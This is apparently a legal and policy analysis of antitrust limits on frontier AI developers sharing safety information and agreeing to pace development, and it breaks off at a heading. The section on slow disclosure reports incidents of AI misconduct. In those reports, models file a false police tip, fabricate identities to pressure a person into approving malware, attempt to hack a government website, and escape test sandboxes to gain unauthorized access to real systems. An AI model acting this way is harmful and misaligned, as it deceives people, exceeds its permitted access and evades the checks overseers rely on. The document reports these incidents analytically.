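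As of 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, but not the text of the agreement, a log of exchanges or any usage figures. Outsiders can't tell how often members send warnings or whether one firm supplies most of them. It's also unclear whether reports on capabilities of concern cover models still in training, which matters most for competition. The Forum states that its legal and technical systems ensure compliance with antitrust law. That may well be true, but outsiders have no evidence beyond the Forum's statement.

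Secrecy about the contents of the reports is reasonable, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker. Secrecy about the number of reports or the general terms of the agreement is much harder to justify.

### How an exchange harms competition without a deal on price

Competitively sensitive information means non-public facts, such as prices, release dates or compute plans, that let rivals predict or match one another's conduct. Rivals who exchange it can weaken competition even if they never agree on anything.

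Suppose developer A has a better model ready in March, and waiting until June would save it $60 million in computing costs. A thinks there is a 50% chance that developer B will release a strong model before June. If that happened while A was waiting, A would lose $200 million in sales. The expected loss from waiting is $100 million, which is more than the saving, so A releases in March. But suppose an engineer at B mentions to A that B's model won't be ready until September. A's expected loss falls to zero, so it waits. Its customers get the better model three months later, though neither firm made a promise or mentioned a price.

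A might spend those three months on safety testing, which is why people who want developers to slow down are interested in release dates. But the delay harms customers just as much whether or not A uses it for testing.

The harm an exchange of information can do depends first on its subject. A rival learns almost nothing about a firm's plans from a description of malware, but a great deal from a price list or a training schedule. The information's age also matters, because last year's compute use is a weaker guide to a firm's plans than next quarter's budget.

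Aggregating firms' figures hides less in a small group. If six firms report their planned compute and receive the average, each can multiply it by six and subtract its own figure to get the total for the other five. With two firms, this gives the other's exact figure, so averaging would hide nothing between OpenAI and Anthropic. In 1996 the US antitrust agencies issued guidelines for health care that give a rough sense of what enforcers were once comfortable with. The agencies favoured surveys run by a third party, with data more than three months old from at least five providers, none of which supplied over 25% of any statistic. They withdrew the guidelines in 2023.

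Removing names makes data safer only if recipients can't guess them. With so few leading developers, a report about "a model trained on a very large new cluster" may immediately identify the model's owner.

Who receives the information also matters. A security engineer can use a warning without seeing any commercial data, whereas an executive who sets release dates might change them after hearing a rival's plans. Publication lets customers see the same facts as competitors, though publicly announcing future plans can still send a signal to rivals. Frequent updates also make coordination easier. If firms have a tacit understanding to slow down, weekly figures let them respond at once when one firm breaks it, while annual figures would reveal the breach too late.

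*Antitrust At Scale* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that European enforcers can act against such exchanges without proving a formal agreement. It also describes two recent US appeals court decisions on pricing software, in which the claims depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Both cases concerned prices, so they offer only indirect guidance about compute or release dates.

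### What the 2014 policy statement covers

US enforcers have already dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) was meant to reassure companies that feared legal trouble if they warned competitors about attacks. As agency guidance, it indicates what enforcers are likely to challenge but doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

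The agencies said they would examine the purpose of an exchange, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition. They expected companies that share threat data to be trying to protect their networks. The data is usually technical. For example, a threat signature is a string of data that identifies a particular piece of malware. A company that receives one can block the malware, but it learns nothing about what the sender will charge or build next. The agencies therefore thought sharing such data was very unlikely to raise prices or to reduce output, quality or innovation.

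They relied on a letter the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that wanted energy companies to share security practices, vulnerabilities and eventually live data about attacks. The department didn't object, provided that the companies discussed only physical and cyber security, and not prices, purchasing or future product innovation. The National Law Review's *DOJ Will Not Challenge Cyber Security Data Sharing Platform* (2014) reports that in October 2014 the department also declined to challenge TruSTAR, a platform on which members share incident data and work out remedies.

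The ban on discussing future products makes the statement hard to apply to frontier AI. An energy company can describe malware without mentioning its next product, but for an AI developer, the danger is often the next product itself. If Anthropic told Google that an unreleased model could break into most web browsers, it would be both giving a security warning and revealing product plans.

Discussions about pace and release timing are even less like threat data. They concern output and business plans, which the agencies named in 2014 as information that can raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's analysis similarly concludes that the 2014 statement is a useful model for technical warnings but doesn't necessarily settle questions about coordinating on capabilities, pace or release dates. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, another law firm's analysis, an agreement to slow development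 could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A firm can't avoid that problem by calling its release schedule safety information.

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, from which the statement took its general approach. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they were working on new ones in July 2026. But the statement's reasoning still has official support. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to it in September 2026 and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a specific concern. Congress had already gone further for cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

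### Sorting eight kinds of information

The table applies these factors to eight things developers might want to tell each other. "Neutral intermediary" means a body that the firms don't control and that can receive raw data from each of them without passing it on.

| Information | Safety use | Competitive risk | Safest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak pattern | Others can test for the same weakness and block it | Low | Technical detail only, sent at once; publication after firms have fixed the flaw |
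| Incident report | Others can look for the same failure | Low to medium; it may identify a customer or an unreleased model | Technical detail at once, without names; a fuller public report after a delay |
| Dangerous-capability score for an unreleased model | Warns others that a new danger is close | High; it reveals that the model exists and how good it is | Full score to a neutral intermediary or government; publication at release |
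| Planned release date | Lets defenders prepare | Very high | Confidential notice to government and affected defenders, not to rivals |
| Compute for the next training run | Helps to predict capability or check a promise to slow down | Very high | Neutral intermediary; aggregate figures after a long delay |
| Customer prices | Almost none | Very high | No exchange between rivals |
| Accounts suspected of distillation | Helps to stop people copying capabilities without safeguards | High; firms may jointly shut out a customer | Technical detail through a neutral intermediary, with each firm making its own decision |
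| Proposed common threshold | Gives everyone the same trigger for extra safeguards | Medium; members may choose one that suits them | Publication in draft, with comments from outsiders |

The score for an unreleased model is hard to share because every way of reducing the harm to competition also weakens the warning. If the developer waits until release, the warning comes too late for anyone who needed to prepare. If it reports only that the model has crossed a danger threshold, rivals learn less about the model's quality but still learn that it exists. Sending the full score to a government laboratory or independent evaluator is usually better, because the recipient can warn the right people and has no competing model to sell. Rivals should get the details only when they can use them, for example to check their own models for the same dangerous skill.

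In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests, described in its annual report. Developers would publish some results, share others only with trusted networks of experts and keep the rest private. The tiers balance openness against the danger of helping someone make a weapon. But competitors can still learn a lot about a forthcoming product from a result that doesn't pose that danger, so the scheme needs a separate competition check.

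A rule against sharing release dates won't achieve much if firms can share compute plans. Suppose a rival learns that a training run will need 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and that the developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Together the chips perform 10²⁰ operations per second, so the run will take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The rival can then add the developer's usual testing period to estimate the release date fairly well. A regulator should therefore consider what a recipient could work out from the shared information as well as the information itself.

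A common threshold is the only item in the table that members have a good safety reason to discuss together and little reason to keep secret. They might, however, pick one that their models can easily stay below, so that nobody has to compete by being safer, or one that is much more expensive for an outsider to test. Publishing a draft gives outsiders a chance to object. The Forum did this when it opened its jailbreak scale for comment, although the members still decide what to do with the comments.

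### Distillation, the hard case

A report about distillation can protect both the public's security and a developer's income. Developers often use distillation legitimately, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over "adversarial distillation", in which someone distils another company's model without permission, often breaking its terms of use.

Members have probably used the Forum to share information about distillation attempts, though the public evidence comes from few sources. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) adds that OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. FDD's *The American AI Sector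 Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, says the three firms announced the plan, but this overstates what Bloomberg had established.

Distillation can be read as a security problem because a copied model may have the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, describes how this can happen. The distiller sends a developer's model thousands of difficult questions and asks it to show its reasoning step by step. It may also ask the model to correct another model's reasoning or explain how it grades answers. The distiller then trains its own model on the replies. The new model can learn to write advanced code, for instance, while learning little of the original's safety training. Meserole testified that state-linked attackers could use the resulting models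 against the United States, and that anyone could misuse them if the distiller released them openly.

The commercial reading is that the developers are protecting their prices. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit, according to a person familiar with the estimates who spoke to Bloomberg. Imitations made this way can undercut the originals and take their customers. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the effort mainly as a defence of the American companies' commercial edge against Chinese rivals that are weakening their pricing power. OpenAI had complained to Congress that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, which is as much an economic objection as a security one.

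Both readings are plausible and predict much the same behaviour. A developer worried about biological weapons and one worried about cheap competitors would both want to find the accounts copying their models. The Forum's list of skills that distillers target doesn't separate the two motives either. It includes mathematics, coding, image analysis and general reasoning, which cover most of what customers pay for.

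Distillation arguably fits the agreement's "threats" category, which covers unauthorised access and lets members name suspected attackers. But members may use threat information only for safety and security. If a member closes an account that was copying its model to build a cheap customer service bot, it protects its revenue, but it is debatable whether it does anything for security.

Sharing lists of suspected distillers can also harm innocent customers. The Forum accepts that every method it describes also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 distillers' accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to distillers. If the developer bans them all, an innocent startup can still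 buy from a competitor. If the developer also sends its list to five competitors and they ban the same accounts, the startup loses access to most of the leading models because of one firm's mistake.

Sharing can also correct mistakes. Suppose two developers have the same customers and the same error rates, and act only against accounts that both detectors flag. They would catch 810 distillers and wrongly flag about 100 innocent customers, so 89% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. This assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently, which they often won't. For example, a university laboratory that asks thousands of hard mathematics questions will look suspicious to both.

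It is therefore much safer for firms to exchange evidence than blacklists. They could share the patterns of questions that distillers use and the networks of fake accounts behind them, but not what each customer pays. Each firm should then check its own records, make its own decision and give the customer a way to appeal. This will miss some distillers, and a firm facing an urgent security threat may have to name an account, in which case it should at least record why.

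### Safeguards and how they fail

Consortia usually promise some safeguards against improper discussion. One is an agenda, a written list of topics that members circulate before each meeting and keep to. This fails if a topic is too broad. For example, an engineer could describe a new model's test results in detail under the heading "capabilities of concern". The agenda also doesn't cover what members say to each other outside the meeting, such as at dinner.

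A consortium can also have a competition lawyer attend its meetings. Any competent lawyer will stop a conversation about prices, but many won't realise that a score on a coding test reveals how close a model is to release. A nervous lawyer may instead block a warning that the law allows. Because the lawyer works for the group or one of its members, they shouldn't count as public oversight.

Separate teams are probably the strongest of the usual safeguards. The information goes to security staff but not to the people who set prices and release dates. This suits jailbreaks, which engineers can fix without consulting the chief executive, but it works badly for the most serious warnings. If a competitor discovers that models of a certain size can help make a biological weapon, the news will change nothing unless it reaches the people who decide on releases. They then can't forget it when they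 plan their next product. The Forum's list of permitted uses has the same weakness.

Logs let an investigator reconstruct who sent what and when, but they are useful only if they're complete and somebody independent reads them. They also miss private calls, and employees who expect a court to obtain the log may write as little as possible. A lawyer commenting on the 2014 statement in the National Law Review wrote that companies need to check how a sharing protocol operates in practice as well as what it permits on paper, and that applies to all these safeguards.

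Sending everything through an intermediary can help, but the effect depends on what the intermediary sends back. An intermediary can spread sensitive information as efficiently as a meeting. In February 2026, the UK's competition authority opened an investigation into major hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a company that provided data services to all of them. The Forum isn't a neutral intermediary, since its board consists of its members' employees.

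### When firms stay silent

A group can comply with competition law and still fail because its members share too little. Reporting an embarrassing failure hurts the developer that reports it and mostly benefits others. The Forum acknowledged in May that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Its agreement is voluntary, so a member can withhold information without breaking it.

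Public disclosure has often been slow. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, almost 12 weeks later. On 23 October it disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had created fake identities during a summer test to pressure a person into approving malware. AI agents also tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, and the research laboratory Transluce reported the attempts to the government on 28 September. Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had recently attributed to the company's agents.

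There may be many more such cases. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which relays a report by Axios, says that tens of thousands of incidents are under investigation and that many are not public. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the laboratories. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. He said the company had to understand petabytes of activity logs and work with the organisations affected. That is a fair reason to delay a full account, but a company can send a short warning before it has read all the logs.

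Such a warning can be valuable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet from misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic might have found them sooner if another developer had reported a similar failure earlier.

The Forum's members may have warned each other through the private channel before disclosing anything publicly, so slow public disclosure doesn't prove that they failed to. But that channel couldn't have helped everyone who needed a warning. Hugging Face wasn't a member, and it detected the intrusion itself. The Canadian government learned of the attempts on its website from an outside laboratory.

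Antitrust law is a poor excuse for withholding a jailbreak or a description of an attack, given what the agencies said in 2014. Antitrust is a more reasonable worry when the warning concerns an unreleased model. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share. If enforcers provide that guidance, they should make clear that firms can warn potential victims as well as competitors.

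The Forum also advises governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, because firms would then limit what they share. This is a real problem, but if sharing triggers no duty to report and firms accept no separate one, governments may never hear about serious failures. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which isn't their regulator and which removes identifying details before it publishes the reports. The law separately requires pilots to report accidents.

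A simpler step the Forum could take right away is to publish each year how many warnings its members sent, how long after discovery they sent them, and how many reached people outside the group. Competitors would learn almost nothing about one another's plans from those figures.

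## How antitrust law treats a safety agreement between rivals

A pacing agreement goes further than exchanging information, because the firms also promise to limit what they do. In the US, such promises fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

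A court first asks whether the firms agreed on anything. If they did, it decides whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applies. Under the rule of reason, it looks at the firms' market power, the harm and benefit to competition, and whether the firms could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. If the firms lose, customers who bought directly from them can collect three times their losses, and each firm is liable for the whole amount. The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes.

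### The pacing proposal

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay behind the current dispute, proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop improved versions of themselves, would be harder still.

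Amodei wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he isn't asking developers to stop training models. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had already proposed that when tests find a dangerous capability in one developer's model, other developers should also pause related work and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

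The second step creates the antitrust problem, because private competitors would decide together how to develop their products. Holland & Knight describes several forms such an agreement could take. Developers could agree on capability checkpoints. For example, a developer whose model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate would have to obtain specified safety certifications before developing or deploying it further. Developers could also agree to limit inputs to AI progress, such as the compute each uses for training, the structure of its training runs, or its use of AI to do AI research. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei concedes these input limits may be "gameable". For instance, a developer that has reached a compute limit could still improve its training data.

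These forms leave developers with very different amounts of freedom. A common standard may only govern how developers test a model, while a checkpoint can require them to pause work until their safeguards improve. A compute limit restricts even developers with excellent safeguards.

Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) summarises Amodei's request as a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on pace. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that the first step he proposes binds only the firm that makes the promise, while the others also bind its competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes a similar distinction, since it covers agreements between firms but not a firm's independent decisions.

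In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei asked for legislation that would include speed limits and controls on pace. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the proposal includes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, meant to stop a model from moving on to its own successor without human involvement. A statute would largely avoid the Section 1 problem, since firms that obey the same law aren't agreeing with each other. It is also generally lawful for firms to ask for such a law together.

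### When public statements become an agreement

Section 1 does not cover a firm that acts alone. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities. If Anthropic chose this by itself, Section 1 doesn't apply. Rivals may even watch each other and make the same choice, because the Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel conduct alone isn't an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court required plaintiffs to set out facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Without that requirement, a firm could face a costly lawsuit just for responding sensibly to the same events as its competitors.

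But an agreement doesn't have to be written or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named them all, so each knew the others had received the same request. The chain asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing the distributors' best films for less than 25 cents or in double features. The distributors largely complied. The Court held that they had conspired, because they knew that the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

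*Interstate Circuit* is probably the best precedent for someone who believes that Amodei's essay led to an illegal agreement. He publicly invited his competitors to slow down, and several of them publicly approved. In that case, however, the cinema chain's letter contained precise terms, which the distributors then carried out. The replies to Amodei contained few terms. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to adopt embedded evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. None of this establishes how much slower anyone would go or for how long, and it's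 hard to say that a firm has committed to a plan if nobody could tell when it had broken it.

Private messages in which the firms settled those details would make the case much stronger. So would a costly delay that no firm would have chosen unless it expected its rivals to delay too. But a delay would be weaker evidence than usual here, because the July break-in at Hugging Face gave every developer its own reason to be careful.

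The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under a separate law, the FTC Act, even if nobody accepts the invitation. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, with using a call to investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. An executive who wants to promote slower development should therefore be careful about saying "we will if you will", particularly with dates and amounts attached.

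Thezvi's *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time during pre-training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In November OpenAI asked other developers to publish the same figures and proposed using them as a pacing measure. Rivals that only publish their figures would be agreeing to very little, but if they also agreed to limit how fast perplexity falls, they would be limiting the quality of their products.

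### The per se rule and the rule of reason

The per se rule covers agreements that almost always harm customers, such as fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing territories. It also covers "naked" agreements between competitors to restrict output, meaning those that serve no legitimate joint project. Courts applying the rule don't consider the firms' size or good intentions, and they don't let the firms argue that the agreement did some good.

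The rule of reason covers most other agreements. The Supreme Court set out the usual steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. It can do so directly, for example by showing that prices rose or quality fell, or indirectly, by showing that the firms have market power and offering some evidence that the agreement harms competition. Market power is the ability to raise prices or hold back quality without losing too many customers.

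The firms then have to show that the agreement also benefits competition. If they can, the plaintiff has to show that the firms could reasonably have achieved the benefit with less harm. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) that firms don't have to use the least restrictive method imaginable. If a court in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, finds no suitable alternative, it then weighs the harm against the benefit.

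A limit on compute looks a lot like a limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court called restrictions on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act prohibits. Defendants could answer that compute is an input, and that judges should hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without studying it. The Court rejected an argument similar to the second in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), where doctors who had agreed on maximum fees said that courts knew too little about health care to apply the per se rule. The Court replied that the rule doesn't have to be justified again for each industry.

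Defendants have a better argument under *NCAA*. The association had limited how many college football games could appear on television, which clearly restricted output. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because teams can't produce a league unless they agree on some things, but the association lost anyway. AI developers would have trouble making this argument, since each already makes and sells models without its rivals' consent. Their argument would be stronger if the limit were a small and necessary part of a genuine joint project. For example, three firms that share a secure test facility might agree not to load a model that the facility can't safely contain.

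### The defence that competition is dangerous

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most important precedent for safety agreements. The society's ethics code forbade its roughly 69,000 members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The government argued that this stopped clients from comparing prices. The society replied that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, leaving the public with dangerous buildings and bridges.

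The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It said Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad." It also rejected a special exception for dangerous products, saying it would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute." If the engineers thought competition was unsafe in their profession, they had to persuade Congress.

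Many arguments for pacing have the same structure, since they blame competition for early releases. There is a respectable reason to distinguish AI, but a lower court is unlikely to accept it by itself. The Court assumed that customers who can choose between suppliers will consider safety as well as price. A customer may well choose a safer model for its own protection, but it has much less reason to pay to protect strangers from a cyberattack. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and competition doesn't usually correct it. However, a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, and the justices knew that when they ruled against the society.

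The Court was just as strict in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor clients at public expense, refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. They said better pay would improve their clients' defence, and many people who worked in the courts agreed that the fees were too low. The city gave in after about two weeks. The Court treated the boycott as price fixing and applied the per se rule. It held that neither the boycott's worthy purpose nor the lawyers' wish to influence the government protected it, since it would also raise their own pay.

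Unlike the lawyers' agreement, a pacing agreement wouldn't set a price or demand money. But its members might still profit from their own restraint, as the lawyers did.

These cases leave some room for safety standards. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition and allowed the society to ask for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), it said that limits on dentists' advertising might help competition because patients find it hard to judge dental services, so a lower court should have looked more carefully before condemning the limits.

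AI customers have a similar difficulty. A hospital can easily compare two models' prices, but not how likely each is to leak patient records. If developers agree on a good test and publish the results, the hospital can choose the safer model, and developers have a reason to compete on safety. A court can count that as a benefit to competition, but it probably can't accept the argument that developers make everyone safer by competing less.

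### Three agreements under the same test

Suppose developer A has 40% of the market for frontier models, B has 25%, C has 15%, and five smaller developers have 4% each. A, B and C, which together have 80%, make an agreement. In a real case, the two sides would argue about these figures for months. If cheaper open-weight models counted as part of the market and doubled its size, the members' share would fall to 40%.

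In the first version, the three firms spend $30 million on a joint laboratory that studies how to detect deception in AI models. They share the results, and each firm keeps its own release timetable. They have clearly made an agreement, but the laboratory is a genuine joint project, so a court would apply the rule of reason. The firms have market power, but the agreement gives them little opportunity to use it, because A still has to worry that B will release a better model next month. They also avoid each paying for the same research separately, which might cost $90 million in total. This version would very probably be lawful.

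Joint research carries the risk that rivals will agree to delay improvements. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers and their trade association over a joint programme to develop pollution controls. It alleged that they had delayed the devices by agreeing not to compete in developing and installing them. The companies settled without admitting this. A, B and C would run the same risk if they promised not to adopt a new safeguard until all three were ready.

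In the second version, the firms write and publish a test that measures how well a model can attack a computer network. Each firm tests its own models and decides for itself how to respond to the results. The agreement restricts the firms very little, so the main risk is to the five smaller developers. If the test costs $2 million per model, A will hardly notice, but a developer with revenue of $40 million would spend 5% of it on testing one model. That matters if large customers start to refuse untested models. The members can reduce this harm by charging nothing for the test, letting anyone comment on it and accepting other good evidence of safety. The agreement would probably be lawful with those precautions, but an excluded developer might have a good case without them.

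Suppose the firms also agree to a capability checkpoint, under which no firm releases a model that fails a test until it has fixed the problem. Each firm can still get ahead by building safeguards faster, so the agreement is arguably a common product standard. But the firms have also agreed to withhold products that customers might want to buy. A court could reasonably apply the rule of reason, and the outcome would be uncertain. The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* would be harder to defend, since one developer's failed test would also delay competitors whose own models had caused no concern.

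In the third version, no member may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model for the next six months. A had planned to use 4 × 10²⁶, B 2 × 10²⁶, and C 8 × 10²⁵. The cap cuts A's training run by three quarters and B's by half. C's run is unaffected, and C benefits because its two larger rivals can no longer pull so far ahead. A court might well call this a naked restriction on output and condemn it under the per se rule, without asking whether six months of safety work would be useful.

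The firms could still lose under the rule of reason. They have 80% of the market, and the agreement makes two of the leading products worse than they would have been. Their best justification is that they need the time for safety, but *Professional Engineers* rules out most of that argument. A plaintiff could also point to less restrictive alternatives. *Il Foglio* suggests properly certified test environments, rapid incident reporting and full civil liability for negligent releases, and asks whether anyone needs a global agreement on pace to keep an agent inside a badly configured test environment. That objection is fair for the Hugging Face incident but less persuasive for recursive self-improvement, where the fear is that models will improve faster than anyone can build safeguards for them.

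Market share affects the three versions differently. If A, B and C each had only 4% of the market, or 12% together, it would be very hard to show that their joint laboratory or common test harmed competition, because customers would have plenty of alternatives. The cap would still put them at serious legal risk, because a court that applied the per se rule wouldn't consider their market share.

If firms would still prefer to race, a pacing agreement between them needs an exact limit and penalties for breaking it. The exact limit makes the agreement easier to prove, and private penalties make it look worse. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs, and they policed the boycott with audits, fines and a private tribunal. The Supreme Court ruled against them and objected that the guild acted as a kind of private government.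 The pacing agreement most likely to work may therefore also be the most likely to be illegal, unless the government imposes it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first court test of these questions began on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, but a judge would first have to certify those subscribers as a class. Their claims about the companies are so far only allegations.

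The plaintiffs claim the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the public replies to it. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes their argument that an agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers. They say such an agreement would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), they also acknowledge that AI may be dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if the most powerful technology companies control its safety through private, self-serving agreements.

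The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove an agreement if public statements are all they have, but they may have more. They allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier, according to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog. Evidence of private meetings in the summer would be far more damaging than Musk's three-word post, but the allegation itself isn't evidence that the companies coordinated then.

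The Legal 500 describes two recent rulings on hotel pricing software that show how much such details matter. In July, the Third Circuit let a case against Atlantic City casino hotels go ahead. The plaintiffs had alleged that the hotels knew their rivals were supplying private data to the same software, and that they largely followed its recommendations even against their individual interests. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. Ninth Circuit decisions bind the California court, though the facts of the two cases differed.

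Harm may be even harder to prove. In another case this year, federal judge Rita Lin dismissed claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation. The consumers who sued had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search options. The AI subscribers face a similar problem because they need to show what they lost, and they sued six days after the alleged agreement. They could point to later events, such as Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training of its next model from November to January. Amodei has said no security incident caused this delay. A plaintiff might argue that Anthropic wouldn't have slowed down without such an incident unless it expected others to do the same. Anthropic can simply answer that it chose a higher safety standard by itself and announced it publicly.

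As a procedural defence, SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Arbitration could make a large practical difference because the clauses often require customers to bring their claims individually, and a person who has lost perhaps $30 has little reason to do so. The plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's request on 27 October. By 16 November, the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

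The latest reported ruling keeps SpaceXAI in the same case as the other companies but doesn't establish that any of them made an agreement. Refusing to split the case also doesn't necessarily settle whether some of the claims belong in arbitration. A decision to let the case continue wouldn't show that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, because at that stage a judge assumes they are and asks only whether they would add up to a violation.

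### What the research statute protects

Congress gave joint research some protection in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, after complaints that fear of antitrust lawsuits was discouraging American companies from working together. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and to standards bodies in 2004.

The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. The members can also limit their damages by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. If the venture later turns out to be illegal, they pay for the actual harm, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the harm. This limit applies only to conduct that falls within the notification.

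Suppose an agreement deprives 10 million subscribers of an improvement worth $5 a month for six months. Their loss is 10 million × $5 × 6, or $300 million. Without notification, the firms could owe three times that, or $900 million. Notification also helps outsiders, because the government publishes the members' names and the venture's objectives in the Federal Register. A journalist can check whether a consortium has filed a notification and what it said its research was for.

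The Act fits a joint safety laboratory well but not a compute cap, because it excludes agreements that restrict members' other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of the venture's confidential information. Putting the cap in the same contract as the laboratory wouldn't bring it under the Act. The Act also excludes most agreements about marketing or distributing a product, and exchanges of cost, sales or price information that the joint project doesn't need.

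The Act probably covers the joint research needed to develop a common test. A body that turns the test into a standard can also get protection, but only if its procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. A closed consortium would have trouble meeting those requirements. Even if it met them, this part of the Act protects the standards body, not the competing companies that take part. Holland & Knight therefore describes the Act as only partial protection for pacing agreements.

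### The European route

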